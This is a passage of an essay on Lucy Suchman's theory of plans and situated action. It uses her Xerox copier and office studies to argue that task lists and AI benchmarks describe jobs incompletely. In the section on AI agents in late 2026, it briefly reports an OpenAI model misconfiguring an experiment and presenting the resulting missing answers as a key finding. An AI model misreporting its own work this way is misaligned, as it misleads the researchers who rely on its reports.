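# Plans, situated work and AI: why lists of tasks and benchmark scores describe jobs incompletely

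## What it means to describe work formally

People who manage, study or automate work usually start from a written version of it, such as a supervisor's procedure, a recruiter's job description, an economist's list of tasks, or a company's test of whether its AI system can do the job. Since the 1980s, some anthropologists and sociologists have argued that these documents describe jobs incompletely because people decide much of what they do on the spot. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman developed the best-known version of this argument while studying office machines at Xerox, and researchers now use it to judge AI tests and forecasts about AI and employment.

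Suppose a clerk opens a supplier's invoice for 500 boxes of gloves. The purchase order is also for 500 boxes, but the warehouse has logged only 480, and the invoiced price is 4% above the price on the order. The clerk remembers that this supplier often ships in two lots, rings the warehouse, and learns that the other 20 boxes came in that morning. Then the clerk emails the buyer, who agreed to the new price over the phone but never changed the order. The buyer corrects the order, and the clerk files the email with the invoice and releases the payment, twenty minutes after opening the invoice.

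The table describes the same job in five forms. The task statement is taken word for word from *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* on O*NET OnLine, the website for the US government's database of jobs. The job description condenses an older US Bureau of Labor Statistics profile with the same title. The other three are made-up examples.

| Form | The invoice job in that form | Who uses it |
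|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Compare invoice, order and receipt. If price or quantity differs by more than 2%, refer to the buyer. Otherwise approve. | Trainers, auditors |
| Job description | Keeps a company's financial records, including accounts payable | Recruiters, job seekers |
| Task statement | "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information" | Statisticians, forecasters |
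| Test item for an AI agent | Enter this invoice in the accounting package, using the three files in the folder. A script then checks the supplier code and the amount. | AI developers |
| Productivity metric | Invoices closed per clerk per hour | Supervisors |

Every row is accurate and useful to somebody. The O*NET entry even covers some of what happened in the phone call. Its 28 task statements include reporting discrepancies and answering telephones, and in the accompanying survey, 86% of respondents said they talk on the phone every day and 67% said they have face-to-face discussions every day. But none of this explains how the call relates to the invoice, including which discrepancy was worth a call, whom to ring, and when the clerk knew enough to stop asking. The productivity metric is even less informative, since it shows only that the clerk worked slowly for twenty minutes.

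A *formal description* is any fixed representation of work that people use in place of the work itself, and all five rows are examples. A *task inventory* is a standard list of the tasks that make up occupations. One such inventory, O*NET, has a single entry for bookkeeping clerks that covers about 1.6 million American employees, including accounts payable clerks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) counts the inputs, the actions open to the system, its environment and the submission the designers expect as parts of a benchmark task. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software to direct, evaluate and discipline workers. For example, an employer might use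 a program that gives the clerk the next invoice, times the work and flags anyone who falls below the target rate.

### Planning apart from doing

People wanted to write work out in advance and have somebody else carry it out long before there were computers. The most famous advocate of this was the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. At the start of *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he concedes that in a plant with 500 to 1,000 workmen and twenty or thirty trades, the men know far more about the work than their managers do. They learned it by word of mouth and by watching. There might be fifty or a hundred ways of doing each element of a job, and practically nobody had written any of them down. Taylor saw this as a problem that managers could fix by collecting the knowledge, classifying it and reducing it to rules and formulae, which would then replace the judgment of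 the individual workman.

Taylor separates planning from doing because rules and formulae need records, records need a room and a desk, and a man can't work at a desk and a machine at the same time. He adds, with less argument, that planning and execution mostly call for different types of men. So under his system, management writes out each man's task at least a day ahead, with the method and the exact time allowed. A man who does the task correctly and in time earns 30 to 100 percent on top of his ordinary wage.

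Taylor's showpiece was the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company. By his account, the gang there averaged 12½ long tons per man per day, and his team worked out that a first-class man should load 47. They picked a labourer Taylor calls Schmidt, offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15, and told him to lift, walk and rest exactly when another man said so.

Pig iron handling is about the easiest case Taylor could have picked, and he called it perhaps the crudest form of labour. But he also held that his principles apply to every class of work, up to the most intricate, which is harder to believe of the invoice. To write out the clerk's twenty minutes of work the day before, a planner would have had to know about a delivery that hadn't arrived yet and a phone call that the buyer hadn't told anyone about. The planner could write "resolve any discrepancy", but that would hand the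 planning back to the clerk.

### Plans and situated action

While Taylor wanted better plans, Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, questioned what a plan is. She was criticizing the cognitive scientists of the time, who treated a plan as something in a person's head that directs what the person does. On her account, a *plan* is a statement, made before or after the fact, of the steps and conditions by which someone reaches an aim. A plan made beforehand has to be vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances, and one written afterwards leaves out the improvising, so whatever happened looks as if it followed the plan. *Situated action* is her term for action as people work it out in particular circumstances, with whatever people, materials and records are at hand. The clerk's call to the warehouse is situated action, while the note the clerk later puts in the file, "quantity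 variance resolved", is a plan in her sense, written after the fact.

Suchman opens with a contrast between two navigators, taken from earlier anthropologists. A European navigator charts a course and spends the voyage steering back to it. A navigator from Truk, in the western Pacific, has an island in mind and steers by wind, waves, current and stars as he encounters them. He can point to the island at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman argues that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. The European differs only in having a chart to show when someone asks what he did.

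Plans are still useful. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which she distinguishes from a model. A model, in the strict sense, shares the structure of the thing it represents, so someone who builds a model of DNA is claiming that the molecule has those parts in that arrangement. A mapmaker claims much less, and can leave out most of the terrain on the assumption that travellers will have it in front of them. But travellers must work out which part of the map matches which part of the ground, and they can't learn how to do that from the map alone. Similarly, "Refer to the buyer" is a fine instruction for a clerk who can find out who the buyer is and whether they are available.

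Gaps in a procedure or a task list aren't faults in themselves, just as a road map isn't faulty for leaving out trees. They cause problems when someone treats the description as a complete model of the work, for instance by adding up the tasks on a list and treating the total as the job. They also cause problems when the person using the description can't see the work itself.

Suchman took much of this from *ethnomethodology*, a branch of sociology that studies how people produce orderly activity and make sense of one another as they go. Ethnomethodologists study how people give and use everyday accounts of action, including plans, rather than treating those accounts as early attempts at a scientific theory.

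### Three claims

People who bring this argument to AI often run three claims together:

- The incompleteness claim: no formal description of work is complete.
- The forecast claim: what the descriptions omit is large enough to mislead forecasts about AI and jobs.
- The capability claim: AI systems cannot do the omitted part.

They need different evidence, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

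The classic evidence that formal descriptions are incomplete is a classroom exercise by Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology, which Suchman retells. Garfinkel asked his students to write down a simple conversation on the left side of a page and what they and their partners had understood by it on the right. The more exactness he demanded, the more laborious the task became. When he finally told them to assume he would know only what he read, taken literally, they gave up and said the task was impossible. Suchman thinks more time would not have helped, because each explanation they wrote also had to be explained, so they kept producing new content instead of getting closer to the end of a list.

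The argument is good but narrower than it may seem. Readers of real procedures fill in much that is left unsaid, unlike the reader in Garfinkel's exercise, who fills in nothing. A description can therefore be incomplete in his sense and still be full enough to train a clerk. Suchman grants that the gap between plans and action is "uninteresting" for practical purposes, but says that it matters for a science of action. The incompleteness claim is probably true, but on its own it has no consequences for anyone's job.

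The claim about forecasts depends on how much work the list leaves out. Some forecasters use *exposure scores*, which estimate how much of an occupation's listed work AI could do or speed up. If unlisted work takes up a twentieth of the clerk's week, a forecaster can ignore it. If it takes up half, and matching forms was already the quick part, a high exposure score is weak evidence of whether the company still needs the clerk. Someone has to observe the work to find out which is the case, because general reasoning about descriptions can't settle it.

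Tests of AI systems raise the same problem. Hua and colleagues draw on Suchman to argue that an activity becomes a different job when the materials, the tools or the worker's role change. Writing a grant review from a prepared dossier is different work from writing one from a whole archive, because somebody has already chosen the evidence in the dossier. The test item in the table changes the clerk's job in the same way, since the agent gets the three right files, whereas the clerk's difficulty was that two of the three records were out of date.

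The error can also make AI look worse than it is. An agent might do badly on a test because the instructions were poor and there was nobody to ask, but do better in an office where it can message someone. Hua and colleagues cite earlier work which found that flaws in task setup or scoring can make agents' results too high or too low by up to 100% in relative terms. That figure is for flawed tests and doesn't carry over to task lists, but it is a reason not to assume that every omission makes AI look better.

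The capability claim is the one most likely to go out of date. The definition of situated action doesn't restrict it to humans. An agent that can read the company's email, query the warehouse system and write to the buyer can observe at least some of the situation, and experiments would have to show how well it uses that information. The forecast claim depends on the results, because forecasters who overlook the unlisted work will expect too much automation if agents can't do it. If agents can, the unlisted work doesn't protect the clerk from automation, however much of it there is.

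### Where AI agents stand in late 2026

The best AI agents now do long and varied jobs, but they still fail at many. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real freelance projects, with human reviewers judging whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's Chinese technology report *AI打工大排行* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, before its release, helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The same model completed 69.6% of the simulated nine-hour workdays in the ORGWorld test, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds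 AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) rates the model as "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most actual jobs.

The research group Epoch AI has run a test closer to the capability claim, using its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the group gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the output by the standards they would apply to an employee, and the two leading models met 65% of those standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier standards, and a human colleague would have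 had to redo or revise every task. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that called for judgment.

In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, set their text limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup, much as the clerk looking for the gloves suspected the warehouse log. But Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the newer models on real Epoch tasks, and none of them met the employee standard.

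## How people follow a machine's instructions: Suchman's photocopier study

Suchman worked out her account of plans by watching people struggle with a photocopier. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the second edition of the book that grew out of her thesis, she traces the project to a visit by Xerox customer service managers to the company's research centre in Palo Alto. Customers were complaining that a new machine, the 8200, was "too complicated", although an advertisement for it showed a figure in a scientist's white coat and promised that people only had to press the green button.

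The designers couldn't see why, since even an elaborate photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices, where the copier came with written instructions. They were visibly confused, and she was too, so she decided she needed video to find out what was going wrong. She and her colleagues put a copier in the research centre and filmed co-workers trying to use it. These co-workers were scientists and engineers, like the figure in the advertisement, and they also had trouble. Suchman concluded that the problem was unfamiliarity with this particular machine, not a general lack of technical skill.

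Her colleague Richard Fikes designed a computer program, attached to the copier, to coach people through a job. In *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System*, his slides for a talk to Xerox staff in Rochester, New York, Fikes (1983) says he based the design on an analysis of inexperienced users by Suchman and a colleague, Henderson. So the program was already an attempt to fix the problems the observers had seen. Suchman's thesis is about what happened when people used the copier with this program for the first time.

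### How the help system chose an instruction

The copier had a feeder on top that drew in loose originals one after another. To copy from a book, the user had to pull a latch, swing the feeder up and to the left, lay the book on the glass underneath and slide a small cover across it.

The help system began with a form on a video screen, where users entered whether the original was bound, how many copies they wanted, whether to copy onto one side of the paper or both, and whether to staple the copies. Users didn't have to know which part of the machine to use, because the program worked that out with rules. For example, if the original was bound and the user couldn't take it apart, the job had to start on the glass. The program combined the answers into a job specification and used it to select a plan, which in this system was a stored series of steps.

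Some jobs needed two procedures in a row. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets, so someone who wanted five two-sided copies of a bound report first had to make one loose copy of every page, called a master, and then put the master in the feeder.

Suchman reproduces the steps for copying the first page from a bound original:

1. Set the control panel.
2. Tell the user to pull the latch and raise the feeder.
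3. Tell the user to place the original on the glass and close the cover.
4. Make the copier ready.
5. Tell the user to press Start. This requires that the panel is set (if not, try step 1), the feeder is up (if not, step 2), the cover is closed (if not, step 3) and the copier is ready (if not, step 4).
6. Finish printing. This requires that the copier is printing (if not, step 5).

The program always started from the last step and worked back. At the beginning of a job the copier wasn't printing, so the program went from step 6 to step 5. The panel wasn't set, so it went to step 1 and set it. Then it checked from the end again, found the feeder down, and displayed the instruction to raise it. When the user raised the feeder, a sensor registered the change and the program checked again, this time stopping at the open cover. Each instruction the user saw was for the first unmet condition that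 the check found.

This saved a lot of programming because, as Fikes points out, nobody had to work out in advance every situation that might follow each step. The copier could also skip instructions that no longer applied, without keeping a record of what the user had done. One pair found that their original was larger than standard paper and started again with the size reduced. The book was still on the glass under the closed cover, so the program went straight to "Press the Start button". One of the two had just told her partner that it would, because "it did: in the past". But the copier had taken them through all the steps the time before. They didn't notice the difference, which is a good result for a help system.

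The program depended on what the sensors could detect. Fikes's record of the machine's state had 93 fields, including whether the feeder was up and whether the cover was open, but the program couldn't detect whether anything was on the glass. It could detect only one of the two actions in step 3, closing the cover, so a user who closed it over bare glass would still have got the instruction to press Start. The screen for step 5 lists "The first page to be copied is on the glass" as an assumption. Users, however, took a new instruction as a sign that they had done everything on the previous screen correctly.

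Fikes was applying methods from AI research on planning, a field in which he had helped write an early program called STRIPS. STRIPS found a route for a robot, Shakey, by working back from the goal through the conditions that each action needed. A companion program recorded each planned move as made, added a margin of error each time, and had a camera check the robot's position once the errors had added up. Another system, NOAH, coached a person through repairs by asking whether each step was done, and took a yes to mean that the person had understood the instruction and carried it out. The copier's program relied on its sensors instead of asking. These researchers expected plans to go wrong in the world, and they treated what people do as a plan plus corrections. Suchman wanted to test that assumption.

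### What Suchman filmed

Suchman gave first-time users jobs that she had seen cause trouble in real offices, and left the users alone with the copier. She encouraged people to work in pairs, though not all did. Two people who share a job have to tell each other what they think is going on, so a researcher can learn this by listening, without having to ask.

Suchman's chapters on method and results give no total for sessions or participants. She prints more than two dozen excerpts under eight tape numbers, but in two cases the same dialogue appears under two different numbers, so the excerpts come from at most six tapes. Since she also picked jobs she expected to be difficult, the study can't show how often people misunderstand a copier. The excerpts do document particular misunderstandings, and readers can check her explanation of each one because she prints the dialogue alongside the copier's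 displays.

To explain why she filmed people when she could have just read the instructions, Suchman uses an example from the philosopher John Searle, who credits it to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the end the two lists are identical, but they have different purposes. If the man bought pork chops and the detective wrote "bacon", the detective can correct the mistake by changing the list. But if the man's own list said bacon and he came home with pork chops, changing the list won't correct his mistake.

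Searle was interested in how words fit the world, but Suchman argued that neither list describes shopping. The shopper's list gives what he should end up with, but leaves out which aisles to go down, how to find the butter and how to choose between brands. A researcher who records only purchases will produce a list, and may conclude that shopping is structured like one. Similarly, someone who studies copier users by ticking off the steps in the manual will see only whether people complete them. Suchman suspected that if a description of what people did had the same structure as their instructions, whoever wrote it had probably missed something.

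Suchman arranged her transcripts in four columns. The first has everything the users said and did that the copier couldn't detect, including reading aloud, pointing and arguing. The second has the few actions that its sensors registered. The third has what the copier displayed or did, and the fourth has the designer's reason for that response. Only the events in the two middle columns were available to both the user and the machine. A reader can compare the outer columns to find the line where the users' understanding of the situation began to differ from what the designer had expected.

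### Misunderstandings at the copier

One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. They placed the first page on the glass and pressed Start, and a single sheet came out. The screen now displayed instructions to slide the cover back and remove the original, but one of them objected: "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one." Her partner looked at the output tray, then at the screen. After a long pause she asked what they should do, and they both kept studying the screen.

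The copier was working correctly. The sheet was the first page of the master, and the screen showed the correct next step. But the users thought the job had failed and needed to know how to rescue it, while the program displayed only the next step. Later, after finishing the master, they waited eleven seconds for the copier to make the other four copies by itself, then decided they would have to do the whole procedure five times.

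At the start of the job, the screens had shown this pair a paragraph headed "Overview" that explained the master. A person standing beside them could have heard that they hadn't taken it in. Their complaint about the five copies is in the left-hand column of the transcript, which records what the copier had no access to.

In that case the users saw a problem that didn't exist. Another pair made a mistake and got no sign of it until later. They wanted four copies of a loose three-page document, and the screen displayed an instruction to place all of their originals in the feeder. Suchman finds no evidence that they read this. They put in only the first page, as they would have on older copiers that took one page at a time. The table summarizes what followed, using her four columns.

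| Users' talk | Actions the copier registered | What the copier displayed or did | Designer's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| | They put page 1 in the feeder | Instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
| "Where's the Start button?" | They select Start | Makes four copies, then displays the instruction to remove the originals | The copies are made, and the trays need emptying |
| "So it made four of the first?" | They take out page 1 | Instruction to remove the copies | The feeder is empty |
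| "Does it say to put it in yet?" | They put in page 2 | Instruction to remove the originals | The feeder has a document in it |
| One says she has moved the original and put in "the second copy" | | The same instruction stays on the screen | The feeder still has a document in it |

Anyone who knew the machine would have understood what had happened from the user's question, "So it made four of the first?" She looked at the screen as she asked it, but the screen displayed a message that the copies had been made. This was true of the one page in the feeder, and it was also what she expected to read about page 1. By the last row, the pair were waiting for an instruction to press Start again. That instruction couldn't appear because the program would not finish the old job until they took page 2 out. They had no reason to connect the wait with their mistake, which they had made several screens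 earlier and which had apparently worked.

Suchman concedes in a footnote that a designer could easily add a test for this case. The form already asked roughly how many images the user wanted to copy, so a later version could compare that number with the sheets in the feeder. She replies that she learned what the users intended from their talk, and that a test is only a substitute for hearing it. Some misunderstandings will be easier to test for than others. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the problem has no engineering solution. Most of the failures on her tapes were fairly easy to fix once somebody had seen them, but designers had no way to foresee them all.

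The phrase "document cover" caused the most confusion. After placing the original on the glass, users had to slide "the document cover" to the left. On three of the tapes, people thought this meant the big hinged feeder they had just lifted, and pushed it back down. The program then detected that the feeder was down, so it displayed the earlier instruction to pull the latch and raise it.

People interpreted this in different ways. One user mistook the old screen for a new one and told her partner that she must have closed the cover correctly. The partner was less sure: "I didn't slide anything firmly to the left, I just banged it down." Another pair recognised the instruction, went through it line by line saying "We did that", and chose an option marked "Change task description", which took them back to the form about their originals. When they then asked for help, the copier offered to explain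 the questions on the form. On the third tape, the users decided that the copier would carry on by itself. After waiting a while, they decided that they had put the document on the glass badly and were meant to redo it.

These are reasonable guesses if the other party is a person. Someone who repeats an instruction usually means you should do it again or that you got it wrong, and will probably rephrase it if you look puzzled. A person wouldn't repeat it word for word because you had accidentally undone an earlier step. Suchman thinks people were applying what they knew about conversation to something that only resembled it.

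The designers had expected users to ask what the cover was for, so the screen for closing it explained that it shielded the user's eyes from the copier's lights. But these users needed to know which part was the cover. They got out of the loop by repeating the steps until one of them happened to notice the smaller cover inside. "Oh, here's the document cover!" she said, and her partner congratulated her.

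Suchman argues that people talking face to face would have cleared up such confusions easily. The copier study can't establish this, because she didn't film anyone using the machine with a human coach. But she also draws on a closer comparison, Julie Burke's 1982 dissertation, in which instructors explained how to assemble a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, on audio tape and in writing. The important difference was whether the two people could respond to each other, not whether they spoke or wrote. Instructors gave too much detail on tape and on paper, apparently to prevent every possible problem. When they were face to face, they said very little at first and watched to see whether it was enough.

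Human helpers don't always do better, though. Suchman cites research by Coombs and Alty on people who advised new computer users. In the sessions that users found unsatisfactory, the advisers gave solutions without finding out how the user saw the problem, much as rule-based help programs did.

The copier's failures depended heavily on its design. It couldn't detect speech, the glass or the users' hands, and users had no way to tell it that they had already finished the master. One pair in that position tried to trick it by lifting the feeder and putting it down again: "Maybe it'll think we're done." This didn't work, though Suchman notes that it would have if they had also opened and closed the small cover. They finally went back to the form and changed the answer about binding to "no", which was the closest they could get to explaining their situation to the machine.

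A present-day AI system with a camera and a microphone could detect much of what is in the left-hand column, so these tapes are poor evidence about what such a system would miss. They are better evidence of what happens when a program relies on a description of the situation, in this case the answers on the form, after the situation has changed. The answer on the form was still "bound", which had been correct when the pair filled it in. The cognitive scientists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon later argued with Suchman about whether a better description would solve the problem.

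### What instructions leave to the reader

Suchman claims that however well instructions are written, readers still have to work out what the words refer to. She doesn't deny that some instructions are better than others. If the designers had written "the small sliding cover", nobody would have confused it with the feeder, and a line saying "this is page 1 of your master" might have saved the other pair a good deal of worry.

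The designer who wrote "Place all of your originals" didn't know who would read it or whether they would have two pages or forty. A specific number would suit one user and mislead the next, so the instruction leaves the number open, and each user has to decide what counts as "all" for the papers in their hand. That vagueness let one pair go wrong, but it also let the same screen work for everyone else. This is what Suchman means when she says that plans are vague by design.

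Garfinkel had already argued that every set of instructions ends with an unwritten "et cetera" that readers fill in as they go. People who write instructions tend to see this as a nuisance they could remove by being more thorough. Garfinkel compared them to someone who complains that a building's walls block the view of what is holding up the roof.

The tapes also show people successfully filling in what the instructions left out. One user read out that they should pull the latch "and lift up to the left". Her partner took hold of the latch and struggled to lift it, but it wouldn't go. Then she looked at the picture on the screen, said "Oh, the whole thing", and raised the feeder. She could tell from the latch's resistance that she had the wrong object, and once the picture suggested another, the instruction made sense. Another pair pushed at the latch without really knowing what it would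 do. The feeder started to open, which startled them, and they then understood what the instruction meant. In both cases, people began acting on the instruction before they understood it.

Once the feeder is up, "they pulled the latch and raised the feeder" is a good account of what happened, though it leaves out the struggle. Ronald Amerine and Jack Bilmes, whose study of science lessons Suchman discusses, noticed that when all goes well, the instructions themselves serve as the report, and anything else people did is left out as irrelevant.

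But people doing a task don't always know which details are irrelevant. Amerine and Bilmes watched eight- and nine-year-olds try an experiment with two identical pans of water. One child failed with one pan just before or after another succeeded with the other, and the class decided that the second pan was "luckier". Soon children were racing each other to it, and one waited for it while the other pan stood free. Adults know that the choice of pan makes no difference and would leave it out of a written report. The children couldn't learn this from the instructions, which didn't mention luck. They were reasoning sensibly from what they had seen. Suchman treats the ability to tell which details matter as a large part of expertise. On that view, this ability is what a beginner most needs to learn, and the report of a successful job is least informative about it.

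Suchman's contrast between the Trukese and European navigators makes the same point, but it is exaggerated. The anthropologist Thomas Gladwin, whose account she drew on, wrote that Trukese navigation proceeds without any explicit principles or planning. But according to an account in *The Postcolonial Science and Technology Studies Reader* (2011), navigators in the Caroline Islands, which include Truk, use a "star structure" that divides the horizon into thirty-two points, most of them named for where particular stars rise and set. This is a formal scheme that a sailor can learn on land.

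So the islanders had a system too, which is a problem for the contrast with the Europeans but not for Suchman's main claim that people use plans and schemes as resources when they act. A navigator who knows all thirty-two points still has to find the right star through a gap in the cloud and judge how far the current has pushed the boat. If anything, the corrected example suits her argument better, because the navigators rely on a formal description and their surroundings at the same time. The copier users did the same when they looked back and forth between the picture and the latch.

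But they were still beginners doing jobs that a researcher had set, and nobody was waiting for the copies. In the second edition, Suchman calls the study "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry" and describes it as a study of people following instructions, not of how people run copiers during a working day. Someone who uses the same machine every morning hardly looks at the screen. To study people who know their procedures well and have to answer for the results, one has to go to an office, as Suchman (1983) had done in a study of accounting work.

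## How office procedures are carried out

Suchman's *Office Procedure as Practical Action* describes an office that controlled payments for several sites of a large corporation. She finished the study in the summer of 1979. She taped the staff at work and transcribed what they said, because people who describe their work in interviews tend to make it sound more orderly than it is.

Accounting is a hard test for her view of plans. Outside auditors could ask for the files at any time, so the staff cared a great deal about complete and consistent records, and the standards for a good record were unusually explicit. If any office ran by its procedures, this one should have. To pay an invoice, the staff were supposed to go through seven steps:

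1. The purchasing office issues an order and sends copies to the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office.
2. The accounting office puts its copy in a temporary file.
3. The receiving department ticks off items on its own copy as they arrive, and sends a copy of that to accounting.
4. The supplier's invoice comes in the mail, and a clerk matches it with the order and the receiving record.
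5. The clerk checks the price, quantity, sales tax, account numbers and part numbers.
6. If everything agrees, the clerk starts the payment.
7. Once the office has paid, the clerk attaches the three documents to a copy of the check and puts them in the paid file.

When a supplier ships and bills an order in instalments, the clerk pays for what has arrived, notes the payment in the margin of the order and returns the order to the temporary file.

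### A past-due invoice

Most of the transcript is a conversation between K, the clerk who audited these payments, and R, the accounting supervisor. A past-due invoice had arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. K could have simply paid it, but the office first had to establish that it owed the money, and for that she needed to know what it had already paid. The original purchase order was missing. The other evidence didn't agree:

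| Items | Did they arrive? | Payment on file | Supplier's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Settled |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Settled |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | Yes, with item 8 | None | Settled |
| 6, 7 | Yes | None | Past due |

The office's records showed that it still owed money for six items. The supplier asked for payment for two and said that this would complete the order.

K and R decided that there must be another payment somewhere for items 1, 2, 4 and 5. K had been searching by order number because she had no invoice numbers or dates. Now she fetched the supplier's whole folder, and R started going through it. K then remembered a woman at the supplier telling her that the number printed after the order number meant the past-due invoice was the third for this order. K counted the invoices for items 3 and 8 and the one that had just come, which made three. "Then there might not be another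 bill," she said. R didn't respond to this, but asked whether the missing order was in the "problem pile".

K went to check, and later returned to the papers she already had. This time she noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page. She told R, "You're not gonna like this," because nobody had the first page.

K worked out from the sales tax what had been on the missing page. The page in her hand listed three of item 8 for $156, but the tax was $117. At a rate of 6%, for example, that would be the tax on $1,950 worth of goods, so the invoice must have covered much more than item 8. She concluded that items 1, 2, 4 and 5 were on page 1 and that the office had already paid for them. This would explain why someone had filed the packing slips for those items with this invoice, and it fitted the supplier's count of three invoices.

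R told her to ring the supplier and offer to pay for items 6 and 7 in exchange for page 1. As Suchman describes it, the staff paid as though the record were complete, and filled in the documents afterwards where they needed to. An auditor who later opened the file would see no sign of the search. Suchman doesn't report whether anyone found the purchase order.

Suchman insists that the staff weren't faking the record. They wanted to pay what the office owed and to leave a record of how and why they had paid it. The seven steps set out what a finished file should contain, but K and R had to work out for themselves how to complete it. The orderly record was a product of their work, and it is poor evidence of what they did or in what order.

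K and R still relied heavily on the procedure. They knew that something was missing only because the procedure required an invoice and a check on file for every item the office had paid for. Step 5 required a clerk to verify the sales tax, and K used that step to reconstruct a lost page.

Fikes and Henderson, computer scientists at Xerox, had reached a similar view. They argued in 1980 that office workers carry out procedures in a fundamentally different way from computers, because workers often have to plan and solve problems to find out what to do. They wanted to build systems that would help them do this.

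### Articulation work

Much of what K and R were doing was *articulation work*, the sociologist Anselm Strauss's term for fitting tasks, people and departments together into a whole job. Strauss studied hospitals, where a surgical patient might need scans, drugs and an operating theatre. Somebody has to arrange these in the right order and rearrange them when one falls through.

Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star applied the idea to offices and their computer systems in the 1980s. They argued that nobody can foresee everything that might happen in a series of tasks, so people always have to improvise compromises that keep the work going for the time being. R's trade with the supplier is an example.

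Articulation work is the coordinating, checking and repairing that makes separate tasks fit together. Job descriptions seldom list it. Gerson and Star emphasised unforeseen events, but the term also covers ordinary coordination when nothing goes wrong, such as noticing that a colleague is overloaded and taking over one of their tasks.

### Copier repair technicians

Xerox tried to leave much less to the judgment of its copier technicians. According to Orr and Crowfoot, an anthropologist and an engineer who worked on a project with the technicians, the company's official position was that a technician only had to know how to read and how to use hand tools, and would follow the service manual for everything else.

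The anthropologist Julian Orr took the company's three-week repair course for the 1075 copier, then travelled with six technicians for two days each. *Semantics of Procedures* (Moran, Russell and colleagues, 1988) includes his paper. It is the final report to the US Army, which wanted better ways to train people to maintain machines. Orr explains that the 1075's manual broke diagnosis into yes-or-no tests, which led to further tests or to a repair. The manual's writers didn't explain what any test was for, and expected technicians who followed it carefully to solve every problem faster than they could by reasoning.

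One repair took five hours. A new copier in a new building kept crashing, sometimes while idle, with a message that it had failed its self-test. The message listed different parts as faulty at different times, and the copier always ran again after being off for a while. Technicians had already replaced many of its parts, including a damaged cable. A senior technician and the team's specialist then went over it together, telling about a dozen stories of earlier faults as they worked. For a while they suspected the building's electricity supply. They made no progress, so they went to lunch and left the copier to crash again.

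When they came back, a signal from one circuit board was wrong, and the specialist remembered that a shorted cable could destroy that board. Because the board held the copier's settings and billing meters, technicians avoided replacing it without a definite reason. While he was away fetching a new board and the damaged cable, someone who wanted to make copies mentioned that the machine crashed more often when she selected reduction. The cable's crushed wires turned out to run the reduction display. The technicians replaced the board, and the fault never came back.

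The manual's tests hadn't found this fault, but the technicians still used the manual. They would read a whole procedure to work out what it was testing for, and then use the parts that fitted their own theory of the problem. Suchman thinks people generally use plans in a similar way.

Even a correct manual can go out of date when engineers change the machine. In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Brand retells a technician's story about a copier part called a dicorotron. A short in this part used to burn out a circuit board. Engineers improved the board to survive the short, but the copier then shut down and displayed the code E053. The manual listed parts to replace for that code, but the dicorotron wasn't among them. The specialist in Orr's study had twice lost hours to this fault.

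### Working to rule

In a *work-to-rule*, workers who don't want to strike, or aren't allowed to, protest by following the rules exactly. They carry out every check in the rulebook and do nothing beyond what it requires, which slows work down. The tactic can succeed only if the organisation normally depends on people doing things the rules leave out, or skipping things the rules require.

The delay caused by working to rule is evidence that written rules don't describe how a workplace usually runs, but it is little help in estimating how far the rules differ from usual practice. People who work to rule want to cause delay, so they can pick the slowest reading of every instruction. They may also refuse overtime, which would slow the work down however good the rules were.

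Xerox's technicians, by contrast, had to look as though they were following the rules exactly when they weren't. According to Brand, their managers equated good service with uniform service, and uniform service with following the manual. One technician never wrote notes in his manual, in case his service looked nonstandard, but he kept a separate "cheat sheet" for difficult faults.

When the diagnostic procedure had no steps left, the manual's catch-all rule was to replace the machine. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto centre thought the company would have lost its customers if technicians had obeyed this rule. Nobody tested that claim, and the researchers were promoting an alternative to the manual, but the claim is easy to believe because the copier cost $55,000.

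### A print shop with workflow software

Suchman had warned designers against building an office system around the official steps alone. People would still have to search and interpret, but they would have to finish doing so before they could enter anything into the system. *Workflow From Within and Without* (Bowers, Button and Sharrock, 1995) describes something very like this at three print shops, two in the north of England and one in London. A printing company had taken over the work of a British government department, and its contract required it to record each job on the shopfloor as it happened. The company used workflow software, which orders or tracks the steps of a job. The paper calls this software PF2.

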